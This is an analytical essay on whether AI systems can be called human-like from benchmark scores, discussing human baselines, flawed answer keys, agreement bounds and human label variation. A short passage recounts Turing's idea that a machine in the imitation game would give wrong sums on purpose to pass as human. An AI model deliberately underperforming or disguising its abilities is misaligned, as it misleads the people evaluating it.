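# Whether AI systems can be judged human-like by scores against correct answers

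## Correct, human-level and human-like: three different claims

Researchers usually measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that every system receives in the same form. An answer key lists one correct answer for each item, and a system's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Developers often compare that score with one that people obtained on the same kind of test. If the system does as well, they may call it "human-level", which can easily lead to the further claim that it sees, reasons or understands in a human-like way.

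An answer is correct if it matches the key. Calling a score human-level also requires a comparison with how many items people get right. Calling a system human-like makes a claim about how people respond, which needs its own evidence, and a test whose makers never recorded people's responses contains none. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *CogGym*, a collection of 258 psychology experiments that both people and AI models can take. They write that AI research mostly adds up performance against "objective answer keys", whereas experiments on human cognition compare patterns of response across items, conditions and participants. Accuracy rarely captures people's systematic biases, their degrees of belief or the differences between individuals.

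### Where the correct answer comes from

Some answers are correct regardless of what anyone thinks. The sum of 34957 and 70764 is 105721, and the colour of a dress can be measured with an instrument. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group what is in a picture, includes a counting task in which the correct count is the number that the researchers' software drew. These are external labels in the strict sense, because what makes them correct doesn't depend on anyone's response to the item.

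Other labels are decisions. In a test called Word in Context (WiC), each item asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The sentences come from dictionaries and similar resources, and the answer key follows the dictionary editors' divisions between senses. For *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of tests of natural-language understanding, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) put six WiC items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen. One item paired "Fall asleep" with "She fell to pieces after she lost her work." According to the key, "fall" means the same in both. Seven people agreed and 17 did not. The majority went against the key on three of the six items, so a system that always gave the majority's answer would have scored 50 per cent, no better than chance. Six items are far too few to show how common such cases are in WiC,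 but they do show that the labels depend on editors' decisions about where one sense ends and another begins.

A benchmark's makers can also hire annotators to label each item and use the most common answer as the correct one. Such a key reflects how people respond, so it is hardly an external standard, and a score against it measures human-likeness, but only crudely. The key leaves out how the vote was split, so an item on which all hundred annotators agreed looks the same as one on which 51 did. A system gets full marks if it sides with the majority on every item, but unless the annotators were unanimous throughout, some of them did not.

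Many questions have no external label. Wu and colleagues give the example of who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. The answer key for such a question has to come from somebody's judgement. But scoring treats all labels the same way, so a mismatch counts as an error whether the label came from arithmetic, a dictionary editor or 51 out of 100 annotators.

### Scoring as well as people, and responding as people do

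A system is human-level on a task if it scores as well as people do. It is human-like if it responds as people do, including where they disagree, hesitate or make mistakes. Stated goals for AI have often blurred the two. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024), a philosophy of technology paper, traces the goal of replicating "human-level (or human-like)" intelligence back to the beginnings of AI. It argues that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and often conflated with human psychology as a whole.

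A made-up test shows that a system can be human-level without being human-like. The test has ten multiple-choice questions. On each one, 70 per cent of people pick the keyed answer and 30 per cent pick the same tempting wrong one, so the average person scores 70 per cent. System A gets the same seven questions right on every run, and on the other three it gives an answer that no person ever gives. It also scores 70 per cent, which makes it human-level, but its mistakes are nothing like people's and its answers never vary where people's do. System B picks the keyed answer to each question on 70 per cent of its runs and the tempting one on 30 per cent, so its answers over a hundred runs look like those of a hundred people.

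Is system B human-level? Its average score has to equal the average person's, so against that yardstick the answer is yes. But benchmark papers often take the majority answer of five people as "the human answer". If each of the five is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, then at least three of them are right with probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

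Human performance is now 84 per cent, and system B, a perfect copy of the way people respond, scores 14 points lower. An imperfect copy could fall short of human level on either measure, for instance by making people's typical mistakes more often than people do.

Researchers can test separately whether a model is correct and whether it is human-like by scoring the same answers twice. *More Accurate, Less Human* does this with silhouettes of objects, each of which ten observers also named. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's response matches the object's true class, and agreement with people is the share for which it matches the observers' most common answer. In that study, how well a model did on one measure was not a reliable guide to how well it did on the other.

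### How a human baseline comes about

The score that represents people in such comparisons is called the human baseline, and it can be surprisingly unreliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a well-known case involving ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The reported human error rate was 5.1 per cent, and in 2015 researchers whose model made fewer errors announced that it was the first to "surpass human-level performance". A later, more careful study of people on ImageNet gave very different results. The textbook criticises many researchers for treating the result of any ad hoc test on some set of people as human accuracy.

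Declerck and colleagues looked into how the makers of language benchmarks arrived at theirs. Their main case is SuperGLUE, a suite of ten English-language tasks on which the leading systems of the time beat the human baseline six times. For most of the tasks the procedure ran as follows. SuperGLUE's makers hired workers through an online marketplace and gave them guidelines and 30 practice items per task. They kept the workers who scored at or above the median in practice, had five of them answer each of 100 randomly drawn test items, took the majority answer and scored it against the key. For the remaining tasks they adopted baselines that other teams had computed in other ways. Four of the ten show the variety:

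| Task | Items that people answered | How their answers became one score | Human baseline | Best of the five leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 100 of 3,245 | majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | all 166 | majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
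| WiC (same meaning or not?) | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

The systems answered every item, but people answered only 3 per cent of those in BoolQ. With a sample of 100 items, a score of 89 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be due solely to which items were sampled. The workers' pay and preparation also varied between tasks. Workers earned \$3.60 an hour on one task and \$23.75 on six others, and for some tasks nobody published the rate.

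In SQuAD1.1, the reader marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Its makers collected at least three workers' answers to each question, then treated one as the human prediction and the rest as correct. The reported human performance therefore measures how often people agreed with each other, and Declerck and colleagues think it probably understates what people can do. The best system beat this figure by 8.3 points, but it would be strange to call its reading superhuman, because the result only shows that it matched the workers' answers more often than one worker matched the others.

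The answer keys contain errors. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the keyed answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In a MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader loses points on items like these, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may have learned the annotators' habits and lose none. There is some evidence that this happens. Declerck and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Nangia and Bowman looked at performance on the items of an earlier suite, GLUE, on which five annotators all agreed. The gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full test.

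As Declerck and colleagues say, none of this proves that people were better than the systems of 2023. The systems have improved enormously since then, but human baselines have not improved as quickly. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image. Of these papers, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Kang and colleagues then tested people on 960 items from ten of these benchmarks, and most of their analysis used two answer options per item. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9 per cent right. When they saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0 per cent. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat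 the second. On one benchmark, with small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 98.95 per cent, but the highest that Kang and colleagues obtained was 60.6 per cent, perhaps because their fixed image size made some details too small to see.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. These details make a human-level claim much easier to check. They don't make it a claim that the model is human-like, because an average score doesn't record which items people missed or what they answered instead.

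### Likeness of responses, of ability and of process

One demanding definition of human-like requires that a system's judgements and behaviour be indistinguishable from a person's. Researchers have drawn this definition from Alan Turing, though the wording is more recent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell which is which. The definition fits this game because a machine does best in it by giving "answers that would naturally be given by a man".

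Those answers need not be correct. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105621. That is 100 too low, the error that results from forgetting to carry the one from the tens column into the hundreds. It would be scored as wrong, but an interrogator might well take it as a sign of a person. Later in the paper, Turing considered the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away, and replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

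Suppose a machine works out the correct sum, 105721, then waits half a minute and prints 105621. Its response is like that of a person who loses track of a digit, but its ability and process are different. It can add large numbers without error, which the person cannot do reliably, and it produced the wrong answer by subtracting a hundred from the correct one. "Human-like" could refer to response, ability or process, and evidence of likeness in one is not automatically evidence of likeness in the others.

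Ability can also stay the same while responses change. People in Kang and colleagues' experiment made many more mistakes when the image vanished after 80 milliseconds, though their eyesight and common sense were unchanged. On process, Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet "is very different from what a man does". Kang and colleagues compare which items people and models get wrong, but decline to draw conclusions about shared mechanisms. It is safest to use "human-like" only for responses, and to state and argue for any further claim about ability or process separately.

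### Who needs likeness

Many AI systems don't need to be human-like. A program that predicts protein structures or next week's weather should be correct, and it would not be more useful if it made the same mistakes as a biologist or a forecaster.

Cognitive scientists who treat an AI model as a hypothesis about the mind need it to reproduce human errors as well as correct answers. If people reliably fall for a certain fallacy and the model never does, its perfect score counts against the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues list other users who need human-like responses. Some researchers want to pilot experiments on simulated participants before running them with people, and companies want to try out products on simulated customers. For them, a system that always gives the best answer, or even the most popular one, is a poor stand-in for a varied public. Designers of systems that work alongside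 people also want human-like behaviour, because users find it easier to work with a machine they can predict.

Whether human likeness should be a general aim of AI is a separate question. Dietrich and colleagues argue that it should not, because humans are not in short supply and AI would do more good by complementing them. A related article in *Science* calls for an alternative to asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge.

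Whether human-like errors make a machine's advice more useful can depend on how accurate people already are. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people judged 50 short cases before and after receiving a machine's advice. On cases that people tended to get wrong, a machine whose errors were unlike theirs helped more, because it was more often right when they were wrong. On cases that people mostly got right, the machine with human-like errors improved their accuracy and the other machine reduced it. Overall, the less human-like machine produced a slightly larger gain, although people advised by the human-like machine came closer to the best result its advice allowed.

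## The argument against judging likeness by an answer key

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that many supposed tests of human-like AI are badly suited to the job. The tests compare a system's answers with an answer key, when they should compare them with the answers that people give. The argument has three premises:

1. A system is human-like on a task to the degree that it responds as people do.
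2. People often depart from the keyed answer, and they do so in systematic ways.
3. A score records only how often a system's answers match the key.

If all three are true, equal scores don't show that a system is human-like, because the system and the people may have missed different items, or missed the same items in different ways. A perfect score on items that people tend to get wrong counts against likeness, because the system is responding differently from people.

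The third premise is hard to dispute. If we know only that a system scored 75 per cent, we don't know which quarter of the items it missed or what wrong answers it gave.

The first premise is the definition of "human-like" given earlier, which is much the same as the one Ying and colleagues use. Someone who thinks likeness is about ability will reject it, an objection that needs separate treatment. But even those who accept the definition have to decide which people they mean. In the made-up test described earlier, 70 per cent of people pick the keyed answer to every question and 30 per cent pick the same wrong one. A system that always gives the keyed answer will match a randomly chosen person on 70 per cent of the questions, while two randomly chosen people will match each other on only 58 per cent ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$). If we only count matches with individuals, the perfect scorer is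 more like people than people are like each other. Yet in a hundred runs it never gives the wrong answer that 30 people in a hundred give. A claim that a system responds like people in general therefore has to be about the whole response distribution, meaning the share of people who give each answer.

The second premise is a factual claim. A well-known example is The Dress, a photograph that spread online in 2015. Some people see the dress as blue and black, others see it as white and gold, and both groups are adamant. The colour of the actual dress can be measured, so there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on what viewers see. A system that always reports the measured colour gets full marks, but its answers don't reflect the disagreement that interested vision scientists.

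### What two scores reveal about agreement

It is possible to work out exactly how much two scores reveal about likeness. Suppose a person and a model answer the same items, and the person gets a share $p$ of them right and the model a share $q$. Let $a$ be the share that both get right. Then the person alone is right on $p - a$ of the items, the model alone is right on $q - a$, and both are wrong on the remaining $1 - p - q + a$. If agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, they agree on a share

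$$c = a + (1 - p - q + a) = 1 - p - q + 2a.$$

The scores give us $p$ and $q$ but not $a$. We do know that $a$ can't be larger than the smaller of the two scores. It also can't be negative, or smaller than $p + q - 1$, because then the share that both get wrong would be negative. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

$$|p + q - 1| \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|.$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, state the same bounds in the course of developing error consistency, a measure of how far two observers are right and wrong on the same items beyond what chance predicts. They also give the agreement to expect if the two observers' errors have nothing to do with each other, which is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Here are some cases, in per cent:

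| Person's score | Model's score | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are unrelated | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 50 | 62.5 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| 98 | 98 | 96 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 75 | 95 | 70 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

In the first row, the person and the model each miss 25 of 100 items. Their scores are identical whether they miss the same 25 items and agree on everything, or miss two entirely different sets of 25 and disagree on half the test.

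In the last row, the amount of agreement is fixed. A model that is always right agrees with the person exactly where the person is right, so they differ on a quarter of the test. A gap between two scores limits how much agreement is possible, and a large enough gap can refute a claim of likeness. Equal scores allow full agreement but don't guarantee much unless both are very high.

This definition of agreement can overstate how closely the model matches the person, because it ignores which wrong answer each gave. On a multiple-choice test, the model in the first row could miss the same 25 questions as the person but choose a different wrong option from the person's each time. The formula would put their agreement at 100 per cent, though they gave the same answer to only 75 questions.

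A gap between a model's score and people's scores counts against the model's likeness to humans only if it is larger than the gaps between people. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people identified objects in images that looked like line drawings. The least accurate person got 61 per cent right and the most accurate got 96 per cent, so these two can have agreed on at most 65 per cent of the images. Nobody would conclude that one of them doesn't see like a human. A perfect score would be just four points above the best person on the line drawings, but well outside the human range on silhouettes, where the ten people scored between 64 and 85 per cent.

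Models differ from people in ways their scores don't measure. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, 34 of 45 vision models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those 34 matched the human pattern of errors as closely as people match each other's.

### How often people depart from the key

This arithmetic would matter little if people nearly always gave the answer in the key. In the revised version of their study, Ying and colleagues tested whether people do. They drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmarks that have a single correct label per item. Seven come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and the other two test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

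Ying and colleagues recruited 117 people online and collected 2,685 responses. Participants dragged a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an answer, rather than choosing between options, and used a second slider to show how confident they were. Open-ended answer options each got their own slider. To compare the results with the key, the researchers converted the agreement ratings into choices. If a question had several sliders, the highest-rated option counted as the participant's answer. If it had only one, the answer usually depended on which side of the midpoint the rating was on.

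| Benchmark | What it asks about | Options | Responses that match the key (per cent) | Average responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | hypothetical moral and political choices | 2 or 3 | 88 | 10 |
| BigToM | what a character believes or will do | 2 | 82 | 9.5 |
| Irony identification | whether a text is ironic | 2 | 73 | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | worlds that break the ordinary rules | 2 | 73 | 7 |
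| Dark humour detection | whether a text is meant as a joke | 2 | 73 | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | whether an act is acceptable | 2 | 72 | 11 |
| Social IQA | everyday social situations | 3 | 68 | 6 |
| Ambiguous story task | unclear social situations | 4 | 53 | 4 |
| Social support | whether a remark is supportive | 3 | 45 | 11 |

The average over the nine benchmarks is 69.7 per cent, so about three responses in ten did not match the key. Ying and colleagues describe the result for social support as below chance, which they put at 50 per cent. That seems to be a mistake, because the task has three possible labels (supportive, neutral and unsupportive) and the researchers divided the slider into thirds. Someone who placed the slider at random would match the key about 33 per cent of the time. People scored poorly against the key, but still above chance.

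People often depart from these keys, but it is harder to tell from average scores whether they do so systematically, because random slips would also lower those scores. Individual items are more informative. One social-support item, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is unsupportive according to the key. Participants gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive, with a standard deviation of 21.6. With around eleven raters, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the average is about three standard errors above the midpoint, on the opposite side from the key. The researchers picked this item as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but careless clicking is unlikely to explain the result.

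Other items divided people. The key labels "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" as ironic, but participants split between the two ends of the scale. In a Social IQA item, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". The benchmark requires a single choice and counts only the second as correct, but most participants found all three very likely.

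Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on moral judgement, humour and social life because they expected human variation to matter there, so the 69.7 per cent is not an estimate of how often people depart from answer keys in general. They say their recommendations may not apply in the same way to tasks with a standard of correctness, such as theorem proving.

The study also had few raters per item, about ten on average and only four for the ambiguous stories. If 70 per cent of all people would agree with the key on an item, about 15 per cent of samples of ten people will have five or fewer who agree, and about 15 per cent will have nine or more. The averages for whole benchmarks vary less, but the study can't identify very precisely which items divide people.

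Some items lack the context a reader needs. The key labels "It's been five days, no answer, I'll delete Jmabel" as neutral, but readers can't tell who is speaking, or who or what Jmabel is. If ratings of this remark vary, participants may have imagined different situations rather than judged the same situation differently. Ying and colleagues also distinguish between responses that vary because the evidence doesn't settle the answer, as with a blurred object, and responses that vary because a confusing question leads people to answer different questions. They want benchmark makers to be clear about which kind of variation they mean to measure.

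Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used far more data: 2,046 people rated 4,407 short statements, with about 23 people per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89 per cent agreed. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 people out of 21 did. A benchmark designer who marks the second statement as true agrees with 12 of those people and disagrees with nine, and a model that gives the keyed answer resembles the designer. Someone with different ideas of what is obvious might doubt the same model's common sense. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such differences are not only noise, because people hold conflicting beliefs about what is obvious.

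Nguyen and colleagues replaced the answer key with majority opinion. They scored each person and each of 35 language models on agreeing with the majority and on predicting the majority opinion correctly, then took the geometric mean of the two scores as the common-sense score. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. That ranking is out of date because most of the models are now several generations old (the highest-ranked was Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B). The method is still current, and it places each model within the whole range of human scores, which varied so much that they thought it unreasonable to accept any single level as "human performance". However, majority opinion still gives each statement only one label, which hides how divided people were.

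### Whether better labels would be enough

A defender of answer keys can reply that low agreement only shows that the labels are bad. If so, the remedy is to correct the labels and keep scoring.

Benchmarks contain many bad labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, cites a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the audit's title, about 30 per cent of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of common-sense benchmarks in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the labels. Ying and colleagues doubt some published labels because of their own results. If the keyed answer to a chemistry question is wrong, somebody should work out the right one, and polling the public would not help with that.

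But correcting errors doesn't remove all disagreement. *EVADE* (2025), a study of error detection in language data, calls it "human label variation" when annotators give the same item different but plausible labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate this variation from error. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators label the items and explain their choices, then judge the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error only if the annotators who chose it reject every explanation they gave for it, so an item can have two or three acceptable labels.

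This procedure catches slips but not settled mistakes, because someone who still holds the mistaken view will approve their own explanation the second time. That is a serious weakness when compiling a correct key, but it matters much less when studying how people respond, since a human-like system ought to reproduce settled mistakes.

Correcting an answer key can even make it match people's answers less closely. Suppose a benchmark's makers chose the labels by majority vote, and most of the voters shared a misconception about one question. Correcting that question's label makes the benchmark a better test of knowledge, but most people would disagree with the new label.

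The objection does show that the 69.7 per cent combines different cases. A response can go against the key because the key is wrong, because people are divided, or because the person is wrong, and Ying and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened. Thoroughly correcting the labels would remove the first kind of case, so the figure probably overstates how often people depart from a good key. But even a flawless key would guarantee only that scores measure correctness, and the second premise would still be true wherever people are divided or mistaken.

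### Items that nearly everyone gets right

Ying and colleagues admit that collecting human responses is slow and expensive. If 98 per cent of people give the keyed answer, the key might be a reasonable substitute for their responses.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. Kelly and colleagues wanted to find out how reliably language models do simple things, and they don't claim that a high-scoring model is human-like. But if any benchmark's answer key could stand in for people, it should be one like this.

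Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate seeds without calculators, web search or AI. These participants got 80.3 per cent right, which is lower than one might expect on tasks selected for being easy. The researchers then dropped the 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and 115 more after a check for ambiguity, wrong answers and faulty variants. People had got 90.8 per cent right on the remaining 136 seeds, and all four had solved 86 of them. Nobody tested people on the variants, which make up three quarters of the benchmark.

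The 90.8 per cent is probably a little too high, because some seeds will have passed the three-out-of-four rule by luck. If every seed had been equally hard, and each person had an 80.3 per cent chance of solving it, the rule alone would have raised the average to about 88 per cent. A new group of people would likely score somewhat lower than the first group.

The rule also excluded some very human mistakes. One candidate seed asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. Another asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four left one out or added one. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the people rather than to faults in the prompts or the key. So these answers departed from a correct key, and the error looks systematic when three of four people accept the same false premise. The final key matches people's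 answers as well as it does partly because Kelly and colleagues removed the items on which it didn't. That makes sense for their purpose, but they needed the human data to identify those items.

On the remaining items, we can use scores against the key to estimate roughly how often the best model and people agree, but we can learn very little from them about likeness. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, gets 97.8 per cent of the prompts right on a single try. Suppose it does equally well on the seeds alone, and treat the human raters as one observer who scores 90.8 per cent. The bounds then put their agreement between 88.6 and 93.0 per cent. Two observers with these scores and completely unrelated errors would agree on 89.0 per cent, so any system that accurate would agree with people about as often. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about object recognition, where people and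 models are often close to perfect. The items that both get right are weak evidence about whether they work in the same way, and the few errors are the most informative part of the data.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, people and models struggled with different tasks. On the 315 candidate seeds, people scored lowest on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76 per cent) and highest on vision (84 per cent). The 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested on the final seeds did the reverse, scoring 98 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

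These comparisons need caution because the two sets of seeds differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The selection also kept only seeds that at least one of five earlier models had failed, which may have affected which categories look hard for models. A comparison within the final 136 seeds avoids the problem of differing sets. The models averaged 93 per cent on the 50 seeds that one person had missed, and 89 per cent on the 86 that all four people had solved. Whether three or four people solved a seed is a crude measure of its difficulty, but these results give no sign that the seeds people find easiest are easier for the models.

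Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each. The best model did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Each person answered each seed only once, so there is no human figure to compare this with, and we cannot conclude from it that models are less dependable than people on simple tasks.

When people rarely get an item wrong, an answer key is enough to check whether a system gives the answer most people would give. But such items provide almost no evidence about whether the system responds as people do, errors included, because people make so few errors on them.

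### Whether any label is external

The argument relies on a contrast between external labels and people's responses. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, challenge that contrast. They hold that people construct every "ground truth", the machine learning term for data that researchers treat as the true values when they train and test a model. Somebody decided what to measure, which instrument and categories to use, and whose judgement to trust, and other decisions would have produced a different ground truth.

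Högberg and colleagues apply this even to direct measurement. One example is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. A crater counted as fresh only if it was missing from an earlier image of the spot and present in a later one, so some new craters were probably recorded as "not fresh" because nobody had a suitable earlier picture. In another Martian example, a model that sorted the ground into 14 terrain types was right 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers merged the types into five and retrained the model, it was right 92 per cent of the time. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is right until we know what the labels are for. Someone choosing a landing site may or may not need all 14 types.

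A label can depend on human decisions and still be external, as long as what makes it correct isn't how people respond to the item. People decided what "fresh" would mean in the crater catalogue, but given that definition and the available images, a crater doesn't become fresh because most viewers think it looks fresh. Similarly, people invented the decimal system, but the sum of 34957 and 70764 doesn't depend on what most people answer.

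Other labels are much less external than they seem. When radiologists mark scans as healthy or not, their labels are human responses, though from a small and highly trained group. Radiologists disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may judge the same scan differently a second time. Högberg and colleagues object to treating such experts as oracles who are always right, or as sensors that register what is there. A score against radiologists' labels partly measures how closely a system agrees with radiologists. It could support a claim of likeness to them, within the limits of any single label, but it is weaker evidence of correctness than the term "ground truth" suggests.

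Ying and colleagues recommend using human response data instead, but the same criticism applies because researchers construct those data too. Ying and colleagues had to decide whom to recruit, how to phrase the questions and how to convert slider ratings into answers. They cut the social-support scale into thirds, so a rating of 60 counted as neutral. If they had cut it at the midpoint, as they did for irony, the same rating would have counted as supportive.

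Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results on each. The same approach would work for human data, using different groups of participants and different ways of asking. If a model looks human-like only when people answer with sliders, or only when compared with one group of participants, any claim of likeness should state that condition.

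## Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Suppose 60 out of 100 people say a dress is blue and 40 say it is white. They may all be certain but see different colours. They may all see the same murky colour and be 60 per cent confident that it is blue. Or they may all believe it is blue, but most of them clicked at random because they weren't paying attention. The response distribution is the same in all three cases, but a system would have to behave differently in each to be human-like.

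If people are certain but see different colours, the variation is between people, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. If everyone is 60 per cent confident, the uncertainty is within each person, and asking for a graded judgement would reveal it. When people respond carelessly, what they report differs from what they believe.

If 100 people are each 60 per cent confident that the dress is blue and guess in proportion to their confidence, about 60 will say blue. If each of them picked the likelier answer instead, all 100 would say blue, and nobody could tell from the result how unsure they were. Carelessness can produce the same 60/40 split. If everyone believes the dress is blue but clicks at random 80 per cent of the time, the share who say blue is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

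A single forced choice can't separate these groups, but other questions can:

| Group | Same answer when asked again | Ratings from 0 (surely white) to 100 (surely blue) | Choices on an item with an obvious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain but divided | 100% | 60 people at 100, 40 at 0 | unanimous |
| All 60% confident | 52% | everyone at 60 | unanimous |
| Sure it is blue, but careless | 52% | about 20 people at 100, the rest anywhere | 60/40 |

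The 52 per cent is the chance that two independent answers match ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The average rating is about 60 in every group, so researchers who publish only averages lose the information needed to tell the groups apart. People who hear the same question again too soon may repeat the answer they remember, and two people who are equally confident may choose 70 and 90 on a slider. Still, ratings capture a lot that choices miss. In the first version of the study by Ying and colleagues, 58 per cent of slider ratings fell between 20 and 80.

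### The Dress

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe the photographed dress in their own words. Of these, 57 per cent said blue and black, 30 per cent white and gold, 11 per cent blue and brown, and 2 per cent something else. The retailer confirmed that the dress is royal blue with black lace, so people score 57 per cent when their answers are marked against its actual colours.

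Most of this variation seems to be between people. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 participants three to five days later, and only three reported a switch. If everyone had answered at random in the proportions above, about 16 of the 28 would have changed. Perception is less stable over longer periods. Among participants who already knew the photograph, 45 per cent said their perception had switched at some point since they first saw it. Drissi Daoudi (2020) cites a later study in which about half reported at least one switch and about 12 per cent reported frequent ones.

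A person can give the same answer every time without being sure of it. The evidence that viewers of The Dress are sure is mostly indirect. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, point out that viewers have to assume something about the light in the photo to judge the colours. Viewers don't notice how much depends on this assumption, so other people's answers surprise them. Someone who felt torn between two colours would presumably be less surprised.

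Lafer-Sousa and colleagues have a similar explanation. If your visual system takes the light to be bluish, like the sky, it discounts the blue and you see white and gold. If it takes the light to be warm, like a light bulb, you see blue and black. When the researchers put the dress into scenes with clear lighting, most people reported the colours that this explanation predicts. The disagreement therefore depends on the lighting, which is unclear in the original photograph.

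Two people may disagree without any lasting difference between them. For *The role of one-shot learning in #TheDress*, researchers covered large parts of the photograph and showed it to people who had never seen it. Most saw the dress as blue and black when the covers were white, and as white and gold when the covers were black. According to Drissi Daoudi, most people still saw the same colors after the covers were removed, so the way someone first sees the image can determine which colors they continue to see.

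The number of groups people fall into depends on the question. *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other*, which Conway co-wrote, describes an experiment in which students matched the colours in the photo of the dress to patches on a scale from yellow to blue. Their matches were spread along the scale, but when the same students named the colours, they gave two main answers. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also used colour matching, but found three clusters. A model might therefore look human-like when it names colours and much less so when it matches them.

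### What people believe and how reliably they report it

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that arise from ambiguous items, unsure annotators or questions with several right answers, but not from slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views can't all be right.

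The idea was older than the term. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues labelled images with soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each category. That year, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, the task in *VariErr NLI*, and found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of their data. Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, a collection of inference items with 100 labels each, in 2020. Yet Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from such variation still tested their models against single labels.

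Separating variation from error takes more than a definition. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers have long used. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might say two hours in one survey and four in the next. Each answer is a true value plus an error. For labels, Chew and colleagues allow the true value itself to differ from person to person. What annotator $i$ believes about item $j$ is

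$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is the stable way in which this annotator's reading differs from it. Other terms affect how reliably the belief turns into a label: the difficulty or ambiguity of the item for everybody ($\beta_j$), the annotator's general tendencies ($\rho_i$), and whatever happened on occasion $t$, such as tiredness ($\sigma_{ijt}$).

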